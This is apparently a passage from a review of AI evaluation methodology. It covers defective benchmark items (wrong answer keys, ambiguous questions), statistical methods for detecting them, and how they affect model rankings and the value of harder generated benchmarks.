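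OpenAI found similar problems in two benchmarks that use tasks from real software projects. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. In at least 59.4% of these, the tests rejected correct solutions, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark is defective. A model that failed all the defective problems and solved everything else would score at most 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so most of the apparent room for improvement was not real. For SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. OpenAI withdrew its endorsement of that benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

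### Humanity's Last Exam before and after correction

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Guo notes that HLE, like some other benchmarks, was released with only questions that current models had failed. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check every question, with models as assistants. They confirmed 668 questions as correct, repaired and confirmed 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain.

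The table shows the accuracy of five of the tested models on the text questions. "Repaired questions" are those in which the question or its answer key was changed.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Repaired questions, original | Repaired questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
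| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Accuracy rose by 8 to 12 points overall and by 30 to 40 points on the repaired questions. The ratio of these gains suggests that about a quarter of the questions were repaired. The models' ranking on the full set did not change.

Some of these questions turned out to be fairly easy after the repair. Grok 4.1 solved 43% of the repaired questions, but only about 24% of the others. The selection effect would produce this gap, because an easy question with a wrong answer key can pass a filter that requires models to fail.

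However, two other explanations are possible. The other questions include the 689 uncertain ones, many of which may still be defective. Models also helped to find the errors and proposed some of the repairs, so the new answer keys may be biased towards answers that models tend to give. Human experts made the final decisions, which limits this bias but doesn't rule it out. The gains are therefore probably an upper estimate of how much the defects had lowered scores.

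### Finding defects in the pattern of answers

Expert review of thousands of items is expensive, so it helps to know where to look first. If an item is sound, strong models should do better on it than weak ones. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, turned this into a test. In the one-parameter IRT model, the chance of success on every item rises with ability. Let Xⱼ and Xₖ be a model's results on two items (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), and let Pⱼ and Pₖ be its chances of success. If results are independent once ability is fixed, then across models

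Cov(Xⱼ, Xₖ) = Cov(Pⱼ, Pₖ) ≥ 0

because both chances increase with the same ability. An item whose results correlate negatively with those on other items, or with the total score, contradicts the IRT model and deserves a closer look.

Truong and colleagues applied such tests to nine benchmarks. In the best case, experts confirmed that 84% of the flagged questions were defective. An earlier review of GSM8K had identified 88 invalid questions out of 997, and none of the tests flagged all 88. The tests' assumption that a benchmark measures a single ability can also fail. If an algebra benchmark includes one geometry question, and the models that are better at algebra happen to be worse at geometry, that question will correlate negatively with the algebra questions even though it is sound.

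Land and Bikel's audit is larger, with 114 models and 20,986 multiple-choice items from seven benchmarks. They use a four-parameter IRT model, which adds a ceiling d to the guessing parameter g:

P = g + (d − g)σ(a(θ − b))

For a sound item, d is close to 1, so a strong enough model almost always succeeds. If the key is wrong, strong models will choose another answer, and their chance of matching the key can fall below that of a model that guesses. To detect this, Land and Bikel fit each item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. With d = 0, the formula becomes g(1 − σ(a(θ − b))), which falls as ability rises. They flag the item if this curve fits the answers better.

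For example, suppose a two-option question has a wrong answer key. Four weak models guess, and two of them match the key, while four strong models all reject it. A curve that can't fall fits best when it is flat at the average of 25%, which gives these results a probability of 0.25² × 0.75⁶, or 1.1%. A falling curve can give the weak models a 50% chance of matching the key and the strong ones close to 0%. The probability is then 0.5⁴, or 6.3%, which is more than five times as high.

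The next table compares this test with simpler ways of ranking suspicious items. It shows the share of wrong answer keys among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding items where both answers were acceptable.

| Ranking method | Wrong keys in the top 200 |
|---|---|
| Falling curve against rising curve | 95% |
| Share of the ten strongest models that reject the key | 91.5% |
| Share of all models that reject the key | 73.5% |
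| Low discrimination in the two-parameter model | 72.5% |

Most of the improvement over using the plain failure rate to find defective items comes from looking at which models fail. A benchmark builder can get most of that gain by counting how many of the ten strongest models choose an answer other than the key. Of the 874 items that Land and Bikel flagged, 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the other items.

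These figures depend on GPT-5.4's judgment of which keys are wrong, made after reading strong models' arguments for the key and for the leading alternative. Leaving GPT-5.4 out of the 114 models hardly changed the ranking of items, so the test doesn't simply reproduce GPT-5.4's answers. But if strong models share a mistake, both the test and GPT-5.4 will flag a correct key as wrong.

A test for defective questions may have flagged sound ones in GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Land and Bikel assumed that its answer keys, which independent experts had checked, were all correct, but the test still flagged 6 of 165 questions. On these, weak models answered almost at random while stronger ones agreed on a plausible wrong option. A question with a wrong key can produce the same pattern, so a flag should lead to a review rather than automatic removal, which would delete the questions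 on which strong models share a misconception.

The method is less reliable with a small panel of models. Among the 100 most suspicious items, precision was 98% with all 114 models, 90% with 29, 85% with 15 and 71% with seven. Builders of generated benchmarks often have panels at the lower end of this range, such as the 12 models that Sun and colleagues used.

IRT also can't help with items that every model fails, so Land and Bikel removed these before fitting and read them by hand. All 27 items that every generative model failed had either a wrong answer key or no single best answer. Unanimous failure is stronger evidence of a defect here than it usually is, because most of these items offered only two options and guessing alone should have produced some correct answers.

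### What carries over to generated items

People wrote or collected most of the items in these audits, so the error rates are weak evidence of how many defects a generated benchmark contains. That depends on how reliable the drafts are and how the builder checks them. A benchmark whose answer keys come from tested programs may have far fewer defects than HLE. The selection effect still applies to generated benchmarks because it follows from arithmetic. Generators can make it worse because their harder rewrites often start with a high defect rate, and because a loop can produce new versions until the panel fails on one.

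The closest evidence comes from RM-Bench, which Land and Bikel included in their audit. It tests whether a model prefers a good response to a flawed one. For the chat questions, GPT-4o wrote the good responses, and a model then inserted factual errors to create the flawed ones. At the easy level, the good response is detailed and the flawed one is short. The hard level reverses this to test whether a model prefers substance to style.

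The audit flagged 15% of the easy chat items, 13% of the medium ones and 32% of the hard ones. The builders had shortened good responses to make the choice harder, but this ruined many of them. The answer key is wrong in cases such as a question on how to cook snails, where the response marked as better is a one-sentence summary and the other is a complete recipe. For code, mathematics and safety questions, the flagged share hardly changed with difficulty.

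Language models can also introduce a defect when they alter an existing item. One calculus problem asks how far a hawk's falling prey travels along the parabola y = 180 − x²/45 before it reaches the ground. The correct answer is 209.1 metres. When MMLU-Pro turned the problem into a ten-option question, with wrong options written by a language model, the answer key became 198.7. JudgeBench, a benchmark for AI judges, later copied the item with its wrong key.

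### Whether defects change a ranking

Lower scores matter less if the order of the models is still right. Yuan and colleagues argue that this is the case for BenchMaker, their generator. Let ā and b̄ be the observed accuracies of models A and B on N items, and let K be the share of defective items. They assume that both models have the same accuracy p on the defective items. A's accuracy on the sound items is then (ā − Kp)/(1 − K), and the gap between the models on those items is

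(ā − b̄)/(1 − K)

To test whether the gap could be chance, they divide it by its standard error. The standard error also contains the factor 1/(1 − K), so K cancels:

z = (ā − b̄)√N / √(ā(1 − ā) + b̄(1 − b̄))

Yuan and colleagues conclude that a certain amount of unbiased noise doesn't affect the significance of a ranking. (They then convert z into the probability that the ranking is correct as 1 − Φ(z), where Φ is the normal distribution function. This is the wrong way round, since a larger lead would make the ranking less likely to be correct. It should be Φ(z).)

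The cancellation is correct, but it only shows that someone who already has the scores doesn't need to know K. Defects still do harm, because they have already reduced the gap between those scores. Suppose A's true accuracy is 70% and B's is 66%. On 1,000 sound items, z is 1.92. If 20% of the items are defective and both models score 25% on those, the observed accuracies are 61.0% and 57.8%. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 3.2, and z falls to 1.46. The builder would need about 1,730 items to get back to 1.92. Deleting the 200 defective items would raise z to 1.72.

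The assumption that both models do equally well on defective items matters even more. If A scores p_A on them and B scores p_B, the observed gap is

(1 − K) × (true gap) + K × (p_A − p_B)

The table applies this to the same two models, with 1,000 items of which 20% are defective.

| Accuracy on defective items (A, B) | Observed accuracy (A, B) | z |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25% | 61.0%, 57.8% | 1.46 |
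| 15%, 30% | 59.0%, 58.8% | 0.09 |
| 10%, 30% | 58.0%, 58.8% | −0.36 |
| 20%, 10% | 60.0%, 54.8% | 2.35 |

If the stronger model rejects wrong keys more often, as in the second and third rows, its lead disappears or reverses. The order reverses once the difference in rejection rates exceeds 16 points. Adding more items of the same quality then only makes the wrong order look more certain.

Defective questions seem to have distorted the ranking of models on GSM8K. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score of the models they compared, but rose to second place after invalid questions were removed. Strong models solve nearly all of GSM8K's sound questions, so much of the difference in their rankings can come from the defective ones.

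The last row of the table shows the opposite bias, in which defects exaggerate the stronger model's lead, and the HLE results look more like this. Before the repair, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 20% of the flawed questions, against about 8% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1. When a question is ambiguous or missing a condition, a good model may still guess what the author meant, whereas a wrong answer key penalises correct reasoning.

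A model can also do well on defective items because its training data contained the wrong keys. On preference questions, Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 agreed with 78% of the keys their method had flagged, compared with 38% for similar models. They can't tell whether it had seen the benchmark's answers or had learned the same flawed rules from related data. If 20% of a benchmark's items are defective, a 40-point advantage on them would hide a deficit of up to 10 points on the other items.

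Corrections often change rankings much less than they did in these examples. When Guo rescored the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard with corrected labels, no model in the top ten moved by more than two places, although nearly a third of the images had lacked a correct label. The best model's accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, because it gained credit for right answers but lost credit for answers that had matched wrong labels.

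For BenchMaker, the risk depends on how many defects remain and where they are. A manual check found six defective items out of 80, which is compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 15%. Yuan and colleagues suggest estimating K with a language model as judge. In the same sample, their judge flagged five items, but only three of these were among the six defective ones. Its three misses and two false alarms nearly cancelled out, so its estimate of the rate was close, but it would be a poor guide to which items to remove.

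If 7.5% of the items are defective and both models score 25% on them, z falls only from 1.92 to 1.73. B would have to score 49 points higher than A on the defective items to reverse the ranking, which is unlikely. But if all the defective items are in the hardest fifth, as in the worst case for BenchMaker's difficulty labels, they make up 38% of that subset. B would then need to score only seven points higher on them to reverse A's true four-point lead within the subset.

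## Whether harder generated benchmarks separate models better

Lower scores alone don't show that harder items are more informative, so a benchmark builder needs a second measure. Two common choices are agreement with a human-written benchmark and item discrimination. Both provide some evidence for adding difficulty, but a benchmark can score well on either for reasons other than being informative.

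### What each step of BenchMaker added

Yuan and colleagues measured how each part of BenchMaker changed a set of generated mathematics questions. They ran 21 models on the questions from each stage and on the human-written MATH, then correlated the scores from each stage with the MATH scores. In the table, the hardest items are those with the highest difficulty labels. Correctness is a model judge's score for the answer keys, scaled so that MATH gets 1.

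| Version | Correctness | Error rate on hardest items | Correlation with MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 0.692 | 57.0% | 0.654 |
| + varied topics and wording | 0.660 | 54.8% | 0.780 |
| + two steps that correct keys | 0.987 | 43.4% | 0.851 |
| + hardest items fed back as examples | 0.971 | 60.1% | 0.895 |
| + harder strategies (full BenchMaker) | 0.922 | 65.0% | 0.931 |

Correcting the answer keys lowered the error rate on the hardest items by 11 points and brought the scores closer to those on MATH, so removing false difficulty helped. The two difficulty steps then raised the error rate by almost 22 points, and agreement with MATH rose again, although the judge found more wrong keys. Agreement should have fallen if the added difficulty had come mostly from wrong keys, so the rise is good evidence that much of the added difficulty was real.

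Yuan and colleagues found the same pattern in the 2025 preprint, which used 12 of the 21 models. The difficulty steps raised the correlation from 0.838 to 0.935. Error rates were higher in the preprint, probably because most of the nine models added later are stronger.

The error rate alone would have been a poor measure of these improvements. AttrPrompt, a simpler method that only varies the topics, had an error rate of 59.9% on its hardest items, almost the same as the 60.1% in the fourth row. But its correctness score was 0.638, compared with 0.971 in the fourth row, and its correlation with MATH was 0.747, compared with 0.895.

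Another result suggests that the steps changed what the benchmark measures more than how precisely it measures. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o reword each request and generated a second benchmark from the new wording. The models' scores on the two benchmarks had a correlation of 0.989 with direct prompting and 0.988 with the full method. The directly prompted questions thus ranked the models very consistently, but in an order that only loosely matched MATH. Random noise can't explain the mismatch, but wrong answer keys could, since a model that makes the same mistakes as the generator gets credit for them every time.

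### What agreement with an old benchmark leaves open

Yuan and colleagues added the steps in a fixed order, so the table doesn't show what the difficulty steps would do alone. The difficulty steps probably depend on the corrections to the answer key, because without them BenchMaker would often pick items with wrong answers in the key as its examples of difficult items.

The panel also covers a wide range of ability, from Vicuna 7B, a small model from 2023, to DeepSeek-V3, and almost any sensible mathematics test would rank these two correctly. Across the three subjects tested, the average rank correlation between BenchMaker and the human-written benchmarks was 0.967. If a benchmark swapped first place with second, third with fourth, and so on through the 21 models, the rank correlation would still be 0.987. Such a high correlation therefore gives almost no evidence about whether a benchmark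 can separate models of similar ability.

The ordinary correlation has the same weakness. If the relationship between the two sets of scores is linear, with equal scatter at all levels of ability, the correlation of 0.931 would drop to about 0.54 in a group of models whose scores on the generated benchmark are only a quarter as spread out. The correlation of 0.851 from before the difficulty steps would drop to about 0.38. The difficulty steps would still help, but neither version would rank similar models reliably.

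Using MATH as the criterion also favors benchmarks about as hard as MATH. The full method's hardest items had an error rate of 65.0%, compared with 65.2% for MATH. Most of this panel would score close to zero on a benchmark hard enough for today's strongest models, so the benchmark would probably have a low correlation with MATH across the panel, even if it were excellent for ranking the strongest models.

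In the preprint, Yuan and colleagues also removed the answer options, so that models had to produce their own answers. The error rate rose from 76.8% to 86.5%, but the correlation with MATH fell slightly, from 0.935 to 0.915. They suggest that many questions became too hard for nearly all the models and no longer separated them. The change in format may also have contributed.

Comparisons across generators and across subjects also show no simple link between difficulty and agreement with human-written benchmarks. The hardest mathematics items generated by Claude 3.5 Haiku had a higher error rate than those generated by GPT-4o mini (68.4% against 65.0%), but they had a lower correlation with MATH (0.884 against 0.931) and worse answer keys. In creative writing, BenchMaker's hardest items were slightly easier than those of the human-written benchmark, yet the correlation was 0.972.

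### Invalid items and discrimination in BenchBench

Measuring discrimination doesn't require a human-written benchmark for comparison. BenchBench, in which Zheng and colleagues compare how well models write benchmarks, calculates it as the correlation between success on an item and the score on the other items. Ten models answered most of the generated sets. Automatic checks and a judge model removed 10.7% of the 16,669 items as invalid. The table shows the six generators that wrote items for all nine versions of the test, which differ in subject, language and use of images. The accuracy and discrimination figures cover only the items that were kept and had answers a program could check.

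| Generator | Items removed | Average accuracy | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 82.6% | 0.301 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 84.0% | 0.241 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 81.2% | 0.213 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 85.7% | 0.209 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 83.6% | 0.205 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 14.1% | 80.8% | 0.189 |

Across the six generators, the share of removed items correlated with average discrimination at −0.62. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that many sets that look hard are hard because of invalid or ambiguous items. This is plausible because a generator that writes many obvious defects probably also writes some that the checks miss.

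However, six generators are too few to establish this relationship. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation is about −0.95 to +0.38, and without GPT-5 mini the correlation is only −0.15. For the English computer science questions, which had eight generators, the correlation is 0.04. Among those eight, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the smallest share of removed items but the second-lowest discrimination.

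The table also shows no sign that harder sets discriminate better, since the correlation between average error rate and discrimination is −0.08. This is weak evidence too, because the error rates differ by only five points and none of the sets was hard for the panel.

The same project provides much stronger evidence that asking for harder items produces more rejected items. The difficulty levels in its quotas run from 1 (simple recall) to 5 (long, multi-step reasoning).

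| Requested level | Items | Removed by the checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,272 | 4.3% |
| 2 | 4,072 | 6.2% |
| 3 | 5,350 | 10.6% |
| 4 | 3,421 | 16.0% |
| 5 | 1,554 | 19.9% |

With this many items, chance can't explain the trend. It may arise because generators make more mistakes on complex items, or because the judge rejects sound items that it finds too difficult, as *CoDiQ*'s checker did. Question format could also contribute if the higher levels contain more open or structured questions, which the checks removed more often than ordinary multiple-choice ones.

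A human audit was too small to settle this. Two raters examined 146 items, and at least one rater found a fatal flaw in 5 items. They agreed on only one of those. Generators that had more items removed tended to have more of these flaws, but the correlation of 0.46 had a confidence interval from −0.57 to 1.00.

### Adversarial items and the choice of generator

About a quarter of BenchBench's items were adversarial, meaning the generator had to target a likely mistake while keeping the question precise and unambiguous. The checks removed 18.5% of these, compared with 8.1% of the standard items. Zheng and colleagues then measured how much lower the strongest models scored on the remaining adversarial items than on the standard ones.

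The largest drop was 62.1 points, on Qwen3-Next's Chinese-language items about what other people believe and intend, so the strong models solved at most 38% of the adversarial items in that set. Zheng and colleagues call this effective adversarial design, but Qwen3-Next also had the largest share of removed items overall and the lowest average discrimination. Some of the drop could therefore come from wrong answer keys that the checks missed. Zheng and colleagues say that such a drop is informative only if the items are valid and still separate models.

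Choosing the strongest available model as the generator may not solve the problem. Zheng and colleagues gave each model a design score, which rewards discrimination and penalises invalid items and items that weak models solve more often than strong ones. The score's rank correlation with how well the models answered questions was 0.37. At most eight models both generated and answered questions, so the true relationship could be anywhere from absent to strong. Testing a generator's items seems safer than judging it by its leaderboard position.

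The choice of generator can also affect the ranking. Zheng and colleagues compared the answering models' ranking on each generator's items with a reference ranking. In some subjects the ranking was similar whichever model had written the items, while in others it varied a lot. Some agreement may be automatic, because the reference ranking could come from the generated items.

On the English computer science questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.1 points lower on its own questions than on those by other generators. For the other model families, the difference was about three points or less. The panel as a whole also scored about three points lower on Claude's questions, so only part of Claude's gap reflects a particular weakness on its own questions.

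BenchBench instructed the answering models not to show any reasoning, which makes multi-step items harder than in normal use. This could also favour models that reason internally before answering, and the discrimination figures would then partly reflect that advantage.

### Badly written questions can discriminate well

A tool with a similar name, *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), looks for flaws in existing multiple-choice benchmarks. The paper used language models to check up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks against 19 writing rules that educators use, including requirements for a clear question, plausible wrong options and exactly one best answer.

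Ten models correctly answered 75% of the questions with two or more writing errors and 83% of the others. When Balepur and colleagues repeated the analysis with item response theory (IRT), questions with writing errors had higher difficulty and discrimination, so selecting questions on these two measures would have favoured badly written ones.

One possible reason is that stronger models are better at guessing what an unclear question means. For example, a GSM8K question about a carriage ride uses the phrase "twice the cost", which has two readings. Suppose a strong model would solve a clearly worded version 95% of the time and a weak one 80%, and that the strong model guesses the intended reading 90% of the time and the weak one 60%. Their success rates on the ambiguous version would be 85.5% and 48%, so the gap would grow from 15 to 37.5 percentage points. On the IRT scale, the item's discrimination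 would rise by about a fifth. The ambiguous question separates the two models better, but it does so partly by testing how well they guess the author's intention.

Selecting items with high discrimination should remove many wrong keys, but it may keep ambiguous questions or even favour them.

Discrimination also depends on what the total score measures. If many items share a flaw, the ability estimated from them includes skill at coping with that flaw, and other items with the same flaw will appear to discriminate well. Balepur and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 56% and the older Command R 70%, a surprising order for mostly simple questions. One possible cause is trouble with the required answer format. If so, items where the format caused problems would also seem to discriminate well.

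BenchMarker compares different questions, not clear and unclear versions of the same one, so questions with writing errors may differ in other ways. Breaking one of its 19 rules also doesn't always make a question defective. One rule forbids incomplete sentences, but the task in HellaSwag is to complete a text. The average HellaSwag question breaks about eight of the rules. The best single judge matched human labels 82% of the time, while always answering "no error" would have matched 74%.

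Writing errors had only a small effect on rankings. When Balepur and colleagues removed questions with two or more errors, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from second to fourth. But in random subsets of the same size, Gemini already ranked second and Claude third on average. Compared with those subsets, no model moved more than one place.

### Flaws in the benchmarks used for comparison

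BenchMarker's audit also affects how to read the BenchMaker results, because two of the benchmarks that Yuan and colleagues used as human-written references, HellaSwag and MMLU-Pro, have problems. MMLU-Pro is a version of MMLU with extra wrong options written by a language model.

Average accuracy was 79% on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro. However, Balepur and colleagues estimate that the share of questions with more than one correct option rose from 10% to 22%. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The marked answer is "zero", but one of the added options, meant to be wrong, is "does not change". If models choose at random between two correct options, the 12-point increase in such questions would lower accuracy by about five points, almost a third of the drop.

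BenchMaker's questions had a correlation of 0.969 with MMLU-Pro, the highest among the three subjects in the main comparison. Both benchmarks contain wrong options written by language models, so they may share some of the same flaws. Shared flaws would raise the correlation without making either benchmark a better measure of knowledge.

Models don't reliably repair such questions. Balepur and colleagues asked three models to rewrite questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and gave them a list of each question's writing errors. The share with two or more errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten questions had a new error.

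### When a harder benchmark gives the same ranking

Some generated benchmarks are harder than the originals but rank the models in the same order. For example, YourBench, a 2025 tool that writes questions from source documents, produced harder versions of parts of MMLU that kept the original ranking. The unchanged order is reassuring, because large biases from the generator would probably have altered it. But it also means the new questions did not correct any mistakes in the old ranking.

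The harder version may still make the ranking more certain. Suppose two models score 97% and 95% on 500 items. The gap is 1.6 times its standard error, so it could easily be chance. In the one-parameter IRT model, harder items that lower the first model's score to 80% would lower the second's to about 70%. With 500 such items, the order stays the same, but the gap is 3.7 times its standard error and so is unlikely to be chance.

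Neither the error rate nor the rank correlation shows whether harder questions separate models better. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues report that AutoBencher's questions produced 22% more model errors than existing benchmarks. That figure measures only difficulty, and the extra errors could make gaps between models clearer or hide them. A more useful measure would be how many pairs of models each version of a benchmark can separate with confidence, using the same number of items.

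Clear gaps between models don't show that a ranking is right if some of the items are defective, because a consistent bias also produces clear gaps. As with BenchMaker's directly prompted questions, generating a second benchmark with the same model can confirm that the ranking is repeatable, but not that it is right.

### Testing against other tasks

A better test is whether the harder version predicts how well models do on separate tasks that require the same ability. Hofmann and colleagues used this kind of test for Fluid Benchmarking, and Sun and colleagues did so when they removed items to make the mix of difficulties more even. Both studies selected from existing items, so their results don't show whether rewriting items has the same benefit.

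To test whether rewriting helps, a benchmark builder could run the same models on the original items and on an equal number of rewrites, then check which scores better predict results on tasks the generator did not write. These tasks should resemble the benchmark's intended use. For a claim about mathematical reasoning, new problems written and checked by people would be suitable. Another benchmark from the same generator would be unsuitable because it could contain the same mistakes. The comparison would also help in cases such as P2NPCBench, where rewriting narrowed the gap between two kinds of problem and it is unclear which version measured the gap better.

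Zheng and colleagues describe another check, from *Benchmark²* (Qian and colleagues, 2026), which compares models within the same family. If a weaker model often beats a stronger one, the benchmark may be flawed. *Benchmark²* combines this check with measures of discrimination and of agreement between rankings on different benchmarks. The family check needs few resources and no trusted reference, but it shouldn't be used to remove items automatically. Hakim found questions on which smaller models really did better than larger ones, and deleting them would hide a real weakness in the larger models.

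The test also needs many models of similar ability. Almost any benchmark looks good when the models' abilities vary widely. With only ten models, a correlation of 0.54 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.14 to 0.87, which is far too wide to show whether rewriting improved anything.

Training runs could supply these models. A run can save dozens of versions of a model, and neighbouring versions differ only slightly in ability. Later versions are usually better, so the builder knows their rough order in advance and can check it against the outside tasks. Balepur and colleagues suspect that writing errors affect rankings most in such comparisons. If harder rewrites need fewer items than the originals to put these versions in the right order, the added difficulty is useful for tracking progress. The builder would still need to repeat the test with models from different developers, because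 versions from one training run share most of their strengths and weaknesses.
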